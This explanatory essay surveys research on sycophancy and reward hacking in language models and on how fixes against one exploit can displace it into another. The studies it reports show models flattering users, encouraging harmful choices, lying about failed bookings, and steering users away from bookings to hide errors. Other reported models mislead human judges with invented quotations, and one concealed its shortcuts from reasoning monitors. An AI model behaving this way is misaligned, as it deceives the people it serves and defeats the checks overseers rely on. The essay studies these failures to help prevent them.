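OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

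To see how harmless changes can add up this way, suppose the main signal deducts 1 point for each unit of flattery, user feedback adds 3, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two.

| Weight on user feedback | Reward per unit of flattery |
|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 |
| 10% | −0.6 |
| 20% | −0.2 |
| 30% | +0.2 |

Three changes that each add ten percentage points to the weight on feedback would all pass if developers tested them separately, because flattery would still lose points. With all three changes combined, flattery would gain points. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

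Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this problem. John Schulman, a co-author of Gao's study of overoptimization, has argued that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer (quoted in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects). A hired annotator has no stake in whether a stranger's business plan is brilliant, but a user rating an answer about their own plan does.

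OpenAI meant the April update to make better use of feedback, not to patch an exploit, so it is not a case of displacement. But if OpenAI is right, weakening one part of the reward allowed flattery that this part had been limiting to increase, much as the length patch allowed confidence to increase in the earlier worked example.

### Why the checks missed it

OpenAI checked models in four ways before release: automated tests of ability and behavior, hands-on sessions with expert testers, safety evaluations, and trials with a small share of users. The automated tests looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's guidelines for its models included avoiding it. OpenAI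 released the model because of the positive signals from users.

Simon Willison, a developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule its testers' impressions. The user trials could hardly have caught the problem, because they had the same flaw as the reward. They measured approval, which the update had learned to win.

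The flattery was obvious to anyone who read a few conversations, yet it reached users. Even an obvious exploit can escape detection if developers rely on measures that also reward it.

### The repair

OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and says this quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. A rollback brings back the old model with whatever faults it already had. Because it doesn't train the model against anything, it can't shift the model from one exploit to another as a patch can.

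For the longer term, the company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and give volunteers early access to new versions. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to revise its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy. These patches could in principle push optimization toward subtler exploits. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

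Steven Adler, who had warned that a fix might only make flattery less obvious, tested the repaired ChatGPT himself. Posting as sjadler (2025), in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he wrote that OpenAI had not run the right tests and asked what those tests would have shown. In the subtitle of his full write-up, listed in the *‘GPT-4 nonfiction’ directory* on Gwern's website, he calls the results "extremely weird" and adds that we are a long way from making AI behave. Weird results are evidence that the fix did not fully work, but they could mean leftover flattery, needless disagreement or answers that vary with the wording of a question. ChatGPT was also running the earlier model again by then, so some of the faults may be older than the April update.

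### Long conversations with GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, provides better evidence on later fixes. The researchers tested whether chatbots encourage users who are drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 scenarios on subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, mania and homemade physics. They ran every scenario with GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, each through both the chat interface and the API that software developers use, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

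Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors and four helpful ones. The harmful ones were overt praise, raising the emotional stakes, treating a delusional premise as true, and giving dangerous advice. The helpful ones included disagreeing with the user and suggesting outside help. The graders rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

In the chat interface, GPT-4o's score for harmful behavior was about three times as high as ChatGPT-5's. ChatGPT-5 praised users less, escalated less and reinforced fewer delusions. It also suggested outside help more often as a conversation went on, while GPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning. ChatGPT-5 was still more likely to flatter than to push back, and it averaged nearly one point of sycophancy per turn, which could mean mild praise in almost every reply or strong praise in every third one.

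Overt praise and acceptance of false premises both declined in ChatGPT-5. If the model had only learned to hide its flattery, acceptance of false premises should have held steady or increased. ChatGPT-5 did not become argumentative either, since its helpful behaviors, including pushback, increased only slightly. These results favor the view that developers can reduce sycophancy without much displacement, at least among the behaviors that Kirgis and colleagues measured.

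GPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 are different models, not patched and unpatched versions of the same one, so the improvement may have come from something other than training against sycophancy. The test used only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two graders' scores for individual behaviors correlated at just 0.41. The results also depended heavily on the interface and the date. GPT-4o's score for harmful behavior was almost twice as high through the API as in the chat interface. Through the API in August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed on the same scenarios.

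Some users thought OpenAI had gone too far. Kirgis and colleagues cite news reports of a backlash in August 2025 against GPT-5's colder answers, after which OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. The complaints could mean OpenAI had removed warmth that people benefited from, or that people missed being flattered. User ratings can't show which is true, for the same reason that the April trial couldn't.

Sycophancy also still varies by topic in more recent models. Willison quotes figures that Anthropic published in 2026 for conversations in which people asked its Claude models for guidance. Sycophantic behavior appeared in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. A developer who tracked only the overall figure could miss an increase in one of these areas. The figures don't show whether earlier fixes pushed flattery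 into these topics or whether it was always more common there.

### Training a model to ignore the user's opinion

Published methods for training against sycophancy mostly target open agreement. An early and influential method comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They found that sycophancy in Google's PaLM models increased with model size, up to 540 billion parameters, and with training to follow instructions. The models shifted their answers on political questions toward the user's views. They also agreed with sums they otherwise identified as wrong if the user agreed with them first.

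The patch uses existing language datasets to train models to ignore the user's opinion. For example, a dataset might contain a film review labeled positive. A developer can add a user's opinion that the review is negative, then train the model to answer "positive" anyway. The dataset already contains the right answer, so no annotator has to judge anything. A small amount of further training on such examples reduced sycophancy on prompts the models had not seen.

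If the user's opinion is right in half the training examples, it carries no information, and the model learns to disregard it. If the user is wrong in 80 percent of them, a model that can't work out the answer does best by contradicting the user, which would be an overcorrection.

Even a balanced mix can teach too much independence, because real users are often right. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives its own choice a 60 percent chance of being correct. The user picks the other answer, and users who state an opinion on such questions are right 70 percent of the time. If the two judgments are independent, the odds in favor of the model's answer are

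(0.6 / 0.4) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 0.64

That gives the model's answer only a 39 percent chance of being correct, so the model should change it. A model that has learned to ignore users would keep its answer and be wrong 61 percent of the time. Fein and colleagues' correction for sycophancy in reward models had the same problem.

Wei and colleagues measured whether models repeated a view that the user had stated. A model could do well on these tests and still praise bad work or accept a mistaken premise that the user never stated as an opinion. Their results show that the targeted exploit decreased, but they can't show whether other kinds of flattery replaced it.

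### Validation, indirectness and framing

People asking for advice rarely state a belief that anyone could look up. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) therefore uses a broader definition, based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. By this definition, an answer is socially sycophantic if it protects the user's face too much, either by approving of the user or by avoiding anything that might feel like criticism or pressure.

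Their test, ELEPHANT, uses GPT-4o to judge whether answers to 3,027 open-ended requests for advice show any of four behaviors. Emotional validation means comforting the user without any criticism. Indirect language means hedging and making suggestions where firmer guidance might help. Indirect action means recommending ways to cope with the situation without changing it. Accepting the framing means answering the question without challenging a doubtful assumption behind it. For example, one user had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding and wanted to become more fearless. A human adviser replied that fear was a valuable friend, while GPT-4o offered strategies for rebuilding confidence.

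The table compares the average of eight language models from 2023 to 2025 with human answers to the same requests.

| Behavior | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% |
| Indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Indirect action | 53% | 17% |
| Accepting the framing | 90% | 60% |

Cheng and colleagues also collected posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. On average, the models cleared 42 percent of the posters whom the forum had judged to be at fault.

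Surprisingly, GPT-4o was among the most sycophantic of the eight models and Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least. An earlier study that Cheng and colleagues cite, which measured agreement with stated beliefs, found the opposite order for those two. Displacement could explain the reversal if the developers who worked hardest against open agreement had pushed their models toward subtler forms of sycophancy. But models from different companies differ in many other ways, and very few models show the reversal. The two kinds of sycophancy may also be unrelated. There was no standard measure of the subtler forms before ELEPHANT, so they may have been just as common before anyone trained against open agreement.

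*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) applied ELEPHANT's scoring to two open models at the same stage of training, after direct preference optimization, and found a similar contrast.

| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Accepting the framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 89.5% | 87.7% | 81.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 61.2% | 94.3% | 95.7% |

Tülu validates users much less often than OLMo but accepts their framing more often. The same is true on Reddit posts whose authors were at fault, where Tülu validates the author in 51.1 percent of cases and OLMo in 87.6 percent, while Tülu accepts the author's framing in 91.0 percent and OLMo in 70.5 percent. Tülu and OLMo are separate models, not one model before and after a patch, so these differences don't show that reducing validation increases acceptance of the framing.

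### What annotators reward

Optimization can shift from open agreement to accepting the user's framing only if answers that accept the framing score higher than answers that challenge it. Cheng and colleagues looked for such a preference in 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public preference datasets. The preferred answers contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected ones, but the two groups did not differ significantly in indirect action or in accepting the user's framing.

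So annotators reward some subtle flattery, and a patch against open agreement could push a model toward more comforting and hedging. The evidence that annotators reward accepting a user's framing is weaker. If 90 percent of the answers in these datasets accept the framing, as in the ELEPHANT test, and the two answers in a pair are independent, only 18 percent of pairs contain one answer that accepts it and one that doesn't. If annotators had chosen the accepting answer in two-thirds of those pairs, the winners would have accepted the framing about six percentage points more often than the losers, a gap large enough to detect in a sample of 1,404 pairs.

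Under the same assumptions, preference data can't do much to reduce the behavior either. More than four-fifths of the comparisons contain no information about framing, and in the rest, annotators don't clearly favor responses that challenge it. The high rate at which models accept the user's framing could come from earlier stages of training, such as learning to follow instructions, where the usual aim is to answer the question as asked. If so, the behavior isn't new, though researchers have only recently begun to measure it.

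### Asking for criticism

Cheng and colleagues tested six ways to make models less sycophantic on the Reddit posts, including step-by-step reasoning and further training on the forum's verdicts. Step-by-step reasoning made nearly all the models worse. A sentence asking for direct advice, "even if critical", helped most. The table shows its effect when the models had to give a one-word verdict.

| Model | At-fault posters cleared | Blameless posters blamed | Accuracy |
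|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65% → 28% | 21% → 61% | 57% → 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 37% → 17% | 44% → 66% | 60% → 57% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 34% → 8% | 38% → 77% | 64% → 57% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 56% → 28% | 13% → 37% | 65% → 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% → 32% | 14% → 22% | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-4o | 52% → 41% | 5% → 10% | 72% → 75% |

All six models cleared fewer at-fault posters but blamed more blameless ones. The sentence made the first three models harsher toward everyone, and their accuracy fell. The share of blameless posters that Llama 4 Scout blamed rose from 38 to 77 percent. This is overcorrection into needless disagreement, but a developer who tested only on at-fault posters would have seen a large success. The other three models became slightly more accurate. None of the methods improved Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Gemini already blamed 47 percent of blameless posters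 without any patch.

The experiment could not have detected a shift to subtler flattery, because that requires full answers and the model gave only one-word verdicts. Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to avoid each of the four behaviors measured in the open-ended requests, and its scores on all four fell significantly. When they read the answers, they found that emotional validation and indirect language had been fairly easy to reduce, which they attribute to these being mostly matters of wording. But the model now challenged the user's framing superficially, without the useful objections that people made, and the researchers also struggled to get more decisive recommendations without making the advice worse.

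This comes closer to Adler's prediction than anything in the ChatGPT episode, because the instruction changed what the judge could detect more than it changed the advice. But this could have happened without the model seeking a less visible way to flatter. To challenge a framing well, the model has to notice which assumption is doubtful and know what to say instead, and an instruction to object doesn't help with either. There is also no simple rule for it to learn, since the human advisers accepted the framing 60 percent of the time, and a model that always objected would be wrong more often than right by their standard.

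Cheng and colleagues based this conclusion on their own reading of one model's answers under one set of instructions. Prompting also doesn't change the reward, so the experiment shows how hard it is to remove the behavior with instructions, but not where optimization pressure would go during training.

### Warm answers and flattering ones

Some of what ELEPHANT counts as sycophancy may be ordinary kindness. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a test for longer conversations, examined ELEPHANT's scoring with replies from GPT-5.6-Luna. The validation score rose for any acknowledgment of the user's feelings, even when the reply went on to disagree with the user and reach the right conclusion. In one comparison between a correct warm reply and a flattering one, only the framing score distinguished them, but it was also high for correct replies when the researchers varied how the replies were delivered.

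*FIGS* also includes replies written to get the lowest possible score on all three of the behaviors it checked. These replies were cold. They passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate check for whether they gave the user as much validation as the situation called for. A developer who trained a model to lower its ELEPHANT scores could get similarly cold replies and record them as an improvement. The large gap between models and people on validation, 76 percent against 22 percent, is therefore weaker evidence of harm than it looks.

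Yet warmth and agreement tend to increase together in training. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to sound warmer, the models affirmed users' false beliefs about 40 percent more often, though nobody had rewarded them for agreeing with false claims. If the link also holds in reverse, a patch that makes a model less warm should make it agree less at the same KL strength, as with the positively correlated features in the worked example. Its answers would also be colder, like those that users complained about in GPT-5.

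OpenAI's revised system prompt asked for both warmth and honesty, which means separating warmth from agreement, though training tends to join them. In experiments on how sycophantic advice affects people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied the tone of the answers and kept the content the same. Lee told Fortune (2026) that tone did not affect the results. A patch that removes the gushing and leaves the endorsement would make the flattery less noticeable but, on this evidence, would not reduce its effect on users.

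## A filter that stopped lies and taught steering

OpenAI rolled back its update, so we don't know what would have happened if the company had kept training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and filtered out the bad behavior. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tried this with simulated users several months before the ChatGPT episode. They trained the same model with and without a filter, so their results show the filter's effect. In one setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

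### Training on simulated thumbs

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. It held short conversations with simulated users, and another language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Out of 160 conversations, the ten rated highest got a thumbs up and became examples to imitate, and the ten rated lowest got a thumbs down and became examples to avoid. The newly trained model then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

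The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, resembles direct preference optimization but doesn't need two answers to the same prompt. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since users normally rate one answer at a time. The researchers got similar results, though more slowly and less reliably, from a method that only imitates the best conversations.

They built four settings in which a harmful reply could earn a better rating than a good one. The table shows the average rating in each setting before and after training without a filter.

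| Setting | What the user brings | What the model learned | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A wish to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | To encourage it | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking assistance | A request for a booking, which always fails out of the user's sight | To claim that it succeeded | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Action advice | Doubts about a risky step, such as skipping medication | To leave out the dangers | 8.35 | 9.50 |
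| Political questions | A question that hints at the user's politics | To agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The starting model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some action advice conversations. The harmful behavior still appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the best-rated replies were often the kind that safety training discourages. Random variation between replies produced enough of these for training to reinforce them. This makes it less safe to assume that a policy won't learn an exploit just because its starting model rarely shows it.

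Exploits also carried over between settings. A model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings when tested as a booking assistant. Its average rating there was 7.68, compared with 2.91 for the starting model.

### The booking assistant

A user asks the assistant to book a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or event tickets. The assistant sends the request to a booking tool, which returns an error message that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned the error, so the model got less reward for being honest.

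Trained on these ratings alone, the model avoided mentioning the error in three main ways. It claimed the booking had gone through, cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or carried on as if it had never tried.

In one example, a user wants a weekend pass to a film festival but worries that the subtitles will be tiring. The starting model mentions a technical problem and offers to try again. After training on ratings, the model says it has found the information and makes up dates and a price of $50.

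The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to check the conversations for harmful behavior before training on them. They tried four versions of this filter. The first prompted GPT-4o-mini with a general question about harm, and the second with a longer set of principles. In the third, it graded harm from 1 to 5, and they discarded every conversation graded above 2. The fourth used the rejected conversations as examples to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior across the settings, but no version clearly worked best.

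With the filter, the booking assistant stopped claiming success and steered users away from booking. It agreed with the festival-goer that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer before buying a pass. That may be reasonable advice, but the user still didn't learn that the booking system had failed.

This is a clearer case of displacement than the length penalty that left a model overconfident, where a general loss of ability could explain most of the change. The filter reduced the exploit it targeted, but another became more common that also let the model avoid a bad rating for honestly reporting an error.

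Suppose that in one round of training, seven of the ten best-rated conversations contain lies and the other three contain steering. The judge removes the seven with lies, so the model has only steering to imitate. Training still discourages honest error reports, because they remain among the worst-rated conversations.

The way the researchers assigned thumbs may have made displacement more likely, because the top sixteenth of replies in a round always gets a thumbs up, even if every reply is mediocre. Real users can withhold approval from every reply, which would leave less pressure to find a new exploit after a filter removes the old one.

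In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll compared the shift to "whack a mole". Developers can build a detector for the new behavior too, but he said it was unclear whether repeating this would end well. He also called the overall reduction in harm in the booking setting pretty small.

### Why the judge let steering through

The judge's input included the failed booking attempt, and its instructions specified that the user could not see it. The instructions also gave hiding errors as an example of deception, so they already covered the steering replies, which hid an error. The judge still missed them, perhaps because each reply looked like ordinary advice. A rule against a subtle exploit therefore helps only if the checker can recognize that exploit.

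Yet the researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to measure how often the trained model behaved badly, and for that task they gave it a separate label for nudging users away from booking. A model that overlooks steering when asked about harm in general may detect it when asked about steering specifically. That would help only developers who already know about the new exploit.

Some details of the scenarios may have encouraged steering. In several published examples, the user has already expressed a doubt, such as whether a ballet might be slow, so the assistant only has to agree. In some of the event bookings, the error message included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets after an error. Talking the user out of a ticket follows that instruction, so the instruction might have encouraged the behavior and made it look acceptable to the judge. The instruction can't be the whole explanation,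 because the message in the film festival example contained only a warning against giving incorrect information.

It is also unclear whether the filtered assistant was worse for users. Someone who believes a false confirmation may turn up at a restaurant and find they have no table, while someone talked out of a booking only misses an evening they might have enjoyed. Williams and colleagues worry more about how long the behavior would last, because users would eventually discover a false booking and complain but might never suspect the steering. The researchers didn't estimate how much either behavior would harm users.

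The two patches tested also left the incentive in place. An alternative would be to show simulated users that the booking had failed before they rated the reply. A false claim of success would then presumably earn a bad rating, and steering would lose much of its advantage over honesty.

### A filter can also fail without displacement

In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned the harmful behavior. The post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* explains that slightly more indulgent replies earned higher ratings among the conversations that passed the filter, so the model learned to be more indulgent and went further than any of its training examples.

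Suppose a filter discards every reply with a harm score above 2. A reply that scores 1.8 still passes, and if users prefer it to one that scores 1.2, training favors it. The next model's replies will then be a little more harmful on average, and more of them will exceed the limit. The filter caps the harm in each training example, but it doesn't remove users' preference for the more harmful of two acceptable replies.

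The filter failed to remove the exploit rather than displacing it, because the behavior that emerges is the one it targeted. This failure is also easier to notice than displacement. In therapy talk, the share of conversations that the judge rejected rose to almost 100 percent during training, so a developer who tracked it would have known that something was wrong. The judge could also have blocked most of the harmful replies before they reached users, because it recognized them reliably.

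Neither safeguard works as well for booking or action advice, where harmful behavior remained common among the conversations the judge accepted. The filter reduced such behavior in action advice but did not stop it. In one example from a model trained with the filter, a user considers selling counterfeit designer goods. The reply acknowledges a risk, then says there is no right or wrong answer and offers support for whatever the user chooses.

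In the therapy-talk setting, filtering reduced harm somewhat, which fits the view that imperfect patches still help. But it did not solve the problem in any of the four settings.

### Better test scores with little less harm

The researchers also mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training. They took two public sets of comparisons, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF, and trained the model to imitate the preferred answers and avoid the rejected ones. Harm fell in some settings, but only slightly, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training examples.

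The safety data did, however, improve the model's scores on three public tests, on which lower scores are better. The first measures how much a user's hint changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The second measures how much the model's praise for a poem, argument or solution depends on what the user says about the work. The third, for toxicity, measures the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic.

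| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Therapy talk, 2% exploitable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

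The therapy model trained with safety data beat the starting model on every test, but it still encouraged harmful behavior in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on the test scores would have judged the safety data a successful patch. The patch didn't push the model toward this behavior, though, since the model also encouraged harm when trained without it. Safety data improved the model's responses to prompts like those in the tests, while the ratings continued to reward encouragement in therapy conversations.

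The booking model's scores stayed the same to two decimal places. This isn't very surprising, because none of the tests involves reporting whether a task succeeded. The action advice model even appeared less sycophantic after learning to play down dangers.

Averages can also hide harm that affects only a few people. In one version of therapy talk, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model could identify them from notes about their character. It learned to give these users harmful encouragement and to treat the other 98 percent appropriately. Its average rating rose from 4.30 to 6.50 among the exploitable users and from 6.79 to 7.14 among the others. All three test scores were also slightly better than before training.

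Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy model to write down its reasoning before replying, it occasionally described taking advantage of the user, but far more often it justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Training had not included any written reasoning, so these justifications must have been a side effect of rewarding the replies. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Afterward, the model openly discussed fewer shortcuts, but it left a larger share of the shortcuts it took unmentioned.

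### Limits of the simulation

Language models played all the users and gave all the ratings. Real people might be less upset by an honest error report, or might resent an assistant that argues against their plans. The researchers acknowledge that some of the incentives are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and in action advice, users who take the risky step always have a good experience. The researchers aimed to show that such behavior can emerge, not to estimate how common it would be.

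In a real booking service, most attempts would succeed, so the model would have far fewer chances during training to learn how to handle errors. That might slow the shift to steering but wouldn't necessarily prevent it. The assistant can see whether a booking has failed, so it could learn to steer users only after a failure. The result with 2 percent of users shows that a model can learn to behave differently in a small share of conversations.

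The models were also small by current standards. Training on simulated feedback produced harmful behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models too, including the 27-billion-parameter version, but the published examples of filtered training all come from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The judge was also small, and a stronger one might detect the steering. But a stronger policy might learn a subtler exploit, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

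The conversations were only one or two turns long. In tests with up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not increase much further. The published error bars cover differences between conversations but not between training runs, so they can't show how reliably the filter would lead to steering in repeated runs.

### Selected evidence and human evaluators

Steering can earn reward in practice only if real people also approve of misleading answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that they often do. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 computing students to judge the programs, and paid them more for correct judgments.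 The judges didn't know whether they were seeing the model's work from before or after preference training.

The team trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the team based the reward on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

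Training increased human approval in all three cases but barely improved correctness. In the table, the error rate is how often people judged an answer wrongly. The last column shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Human error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
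| Questions, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

With the first reward model, people ended up doing worse than chance. Their comments suggest this happened because, after training, the model defended wrong answers with selected or invented quotations and with arguments that were consistent but untrue or contained subtle causal errors.

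The judges had three minutes per question and would have needed to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish the passage, so most of them must have relied heavily on the model's argument. With more time, they would probably have caught more of the errors. But more careful training data didn't prevent the problem. Approval of wrong answers rose about as much with the first reward model, which was trained on data from evaluators who had no time limit, as with the second. This is evidence against the hope that giving annotators more time would weaken several exploits at once, though the two sets of training data also differed in other ways.

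The programming results resemble a shift from visible flaws to hidden ones. After training, the programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for. Some wrong programs passed every test the human judges wrote. Since correctness barely changed, a larger share of the wrong programs must have failed solely because of less familiar errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs (AUROC 99.3 percent) from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. But it did no better than chance on errors that arose from ordinary preference training. A detector's success on planted exploits is therefore little evidence of how well it will catch those that arise unintentionally in training.

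These experiments mix selected evidence with invented evidence, so they can't show how much a model could mislead people with true statements alone. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) treats misleading people this way as a separate category, called paltering. The filtered booking assistant's remark about tiring subtitles is an example. The study's other categories are empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. It groups all four under "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard to whether they are true.

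The study tested models on 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, and on datasets about selling products and political neutrality. Preference training made the models significantly more indifferent to the truth overall. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering especially increased empty rhetoric and paltering. In political contexts, the most common form of this indifference was weasel words, vague phrases that avoid a clear claim.

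Neither Wen and colleagues nor *Machine Bullshit* tested a patch. Their results make it more plausible that a model could still be rewarded for misleading people under a filter for false statements, since ordinary preference training already favors misleading answers and people approve many of them. But only the booking experiment shows a filter causing a model to move from false statements to subtler exploits, and its users were simulated.

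## Fixes aimed at many exploits at once, and fixes that spread

When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies, the booking assistant could still avoid a bad rating by steering users away. If a correction made the reward favor only quality, the policy would have no exploit to switch to. Several teams have tried to approach this by correcting many features at once, including some they didn't have to name in advance. Other researchers have found that training against one exploit can weaken another.

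### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that developers train separately on the same comparisons. They score each answer with every member and use, for example, the average or the lowest score. If one member overrates lists and the others don't, averaging shrinks the error. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could disagree widely about the answers of an optimized policy. Combining them reduced exploitation, especially when the members differed from pretraining onward rather than only in fine-tuning. But some exploits survived because every member made the same mistake.

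In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in three settings, each with its own exploit. With no defense, the model abandoned correct answers under pushback 71.8 percent of the time, wrote 346 tokens per answer in the length setting, and gamed the visible tests in 60.8 percent of its programs. An ensemble reduced these figures to 51.9 percent, 221 tokens and 43.6 percent.

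A KL penalty alone lowered the three exploit measures to 57.6 percent, 271 tokens and 47.9 percent. Much of the ensemble's benefit may therefore come from weaker optimization. With the ensemble, helpfulness in the sycophancy setting also fell from 77.4 to 65.0. Each run tracked only its own exploit and some measures of usefulness, so the results can't show whether other exploits grew.

Annotators can share mistakes too. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a reward model can discard unlabeled biases by keeping only the factors that every annotator relies on. If one annotator looks at accuracy, clarity and length, and another at accuracy, clarity and politeness, only accuracy and clarity remain. The proof requires that no irrelevant factor influences all the annotators, because a bias they all share is indistinguishable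 from true quality. Confident wording could be such a bias, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers tended to trust it.

### Pairing questions with the wrong answers

Many exploits, such as padding and bold text, work regardless of the question. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different team from RM-Bench's, exposed these exploits by mixing up prompts and answers. To each prompt and its two answers, they added four answers from two other prompts. An answer written for the prompt counts as better than any answer written for another, and two answers written for other prompts count as tied. Each original comparison yields 14 new ones, eight with a winner and six ties.

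In the original data, the longer answer won about 60 percent of the time. In the eight new comparisons with a winner, it should win about half the time, because chance decides which off-topic answers appear. Across the original comparison and these eight, the longer answer's share of wins falls to about 51 percent. The same dilution affects any other feature that doesn't depend on the question, without developers having to list those features. To save computation, the researchers kept only new comparisons that an ordinary reward model misjudged by at least 20 percentage points.

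The reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6 to 84.2 percent. It gained 14 points on difficult chat comparisons and 5 on safety but lost 4 on reasoning. Liu and colleagues also used the reward model to select answers and to choose training data for direct preference optimization (DPO). The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4.

| Method | Reward model | Win rate | Mean length (characters) |
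|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 3,072 |
| Best of 8 | RRM | 47.7% | 1,770 |
| Best of 64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64 | RRM | 62.8% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 1,723 |

The best-of-N rows are more informative because, with N fixed, removing the reward for length should increase whatever else the reward model favors. Judging by the win rates, much of that was quality. Going from 8 draws to 64 raised the win rate by 15 points with RRM and by less than 4 with the ordinary reward model, and RRM's answers didn't get longer.

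Liu and colleagues tracked only two style features, length and a stock opening phrase that they had planted in a tenth of the winning answers. Selection with RRM favored the phrase less than selection with an ordinary reward model. They didn't measure confident tone, but their method might reduce a preference for it, since an answer can sound confident whatever the question. Sycophancy is harder to reduce this way, because whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user wrote. A flattering answer no longer flatters when it is paired with another prompt, so mixing up prompts can't separate flattery from useful relevance to the prompt.

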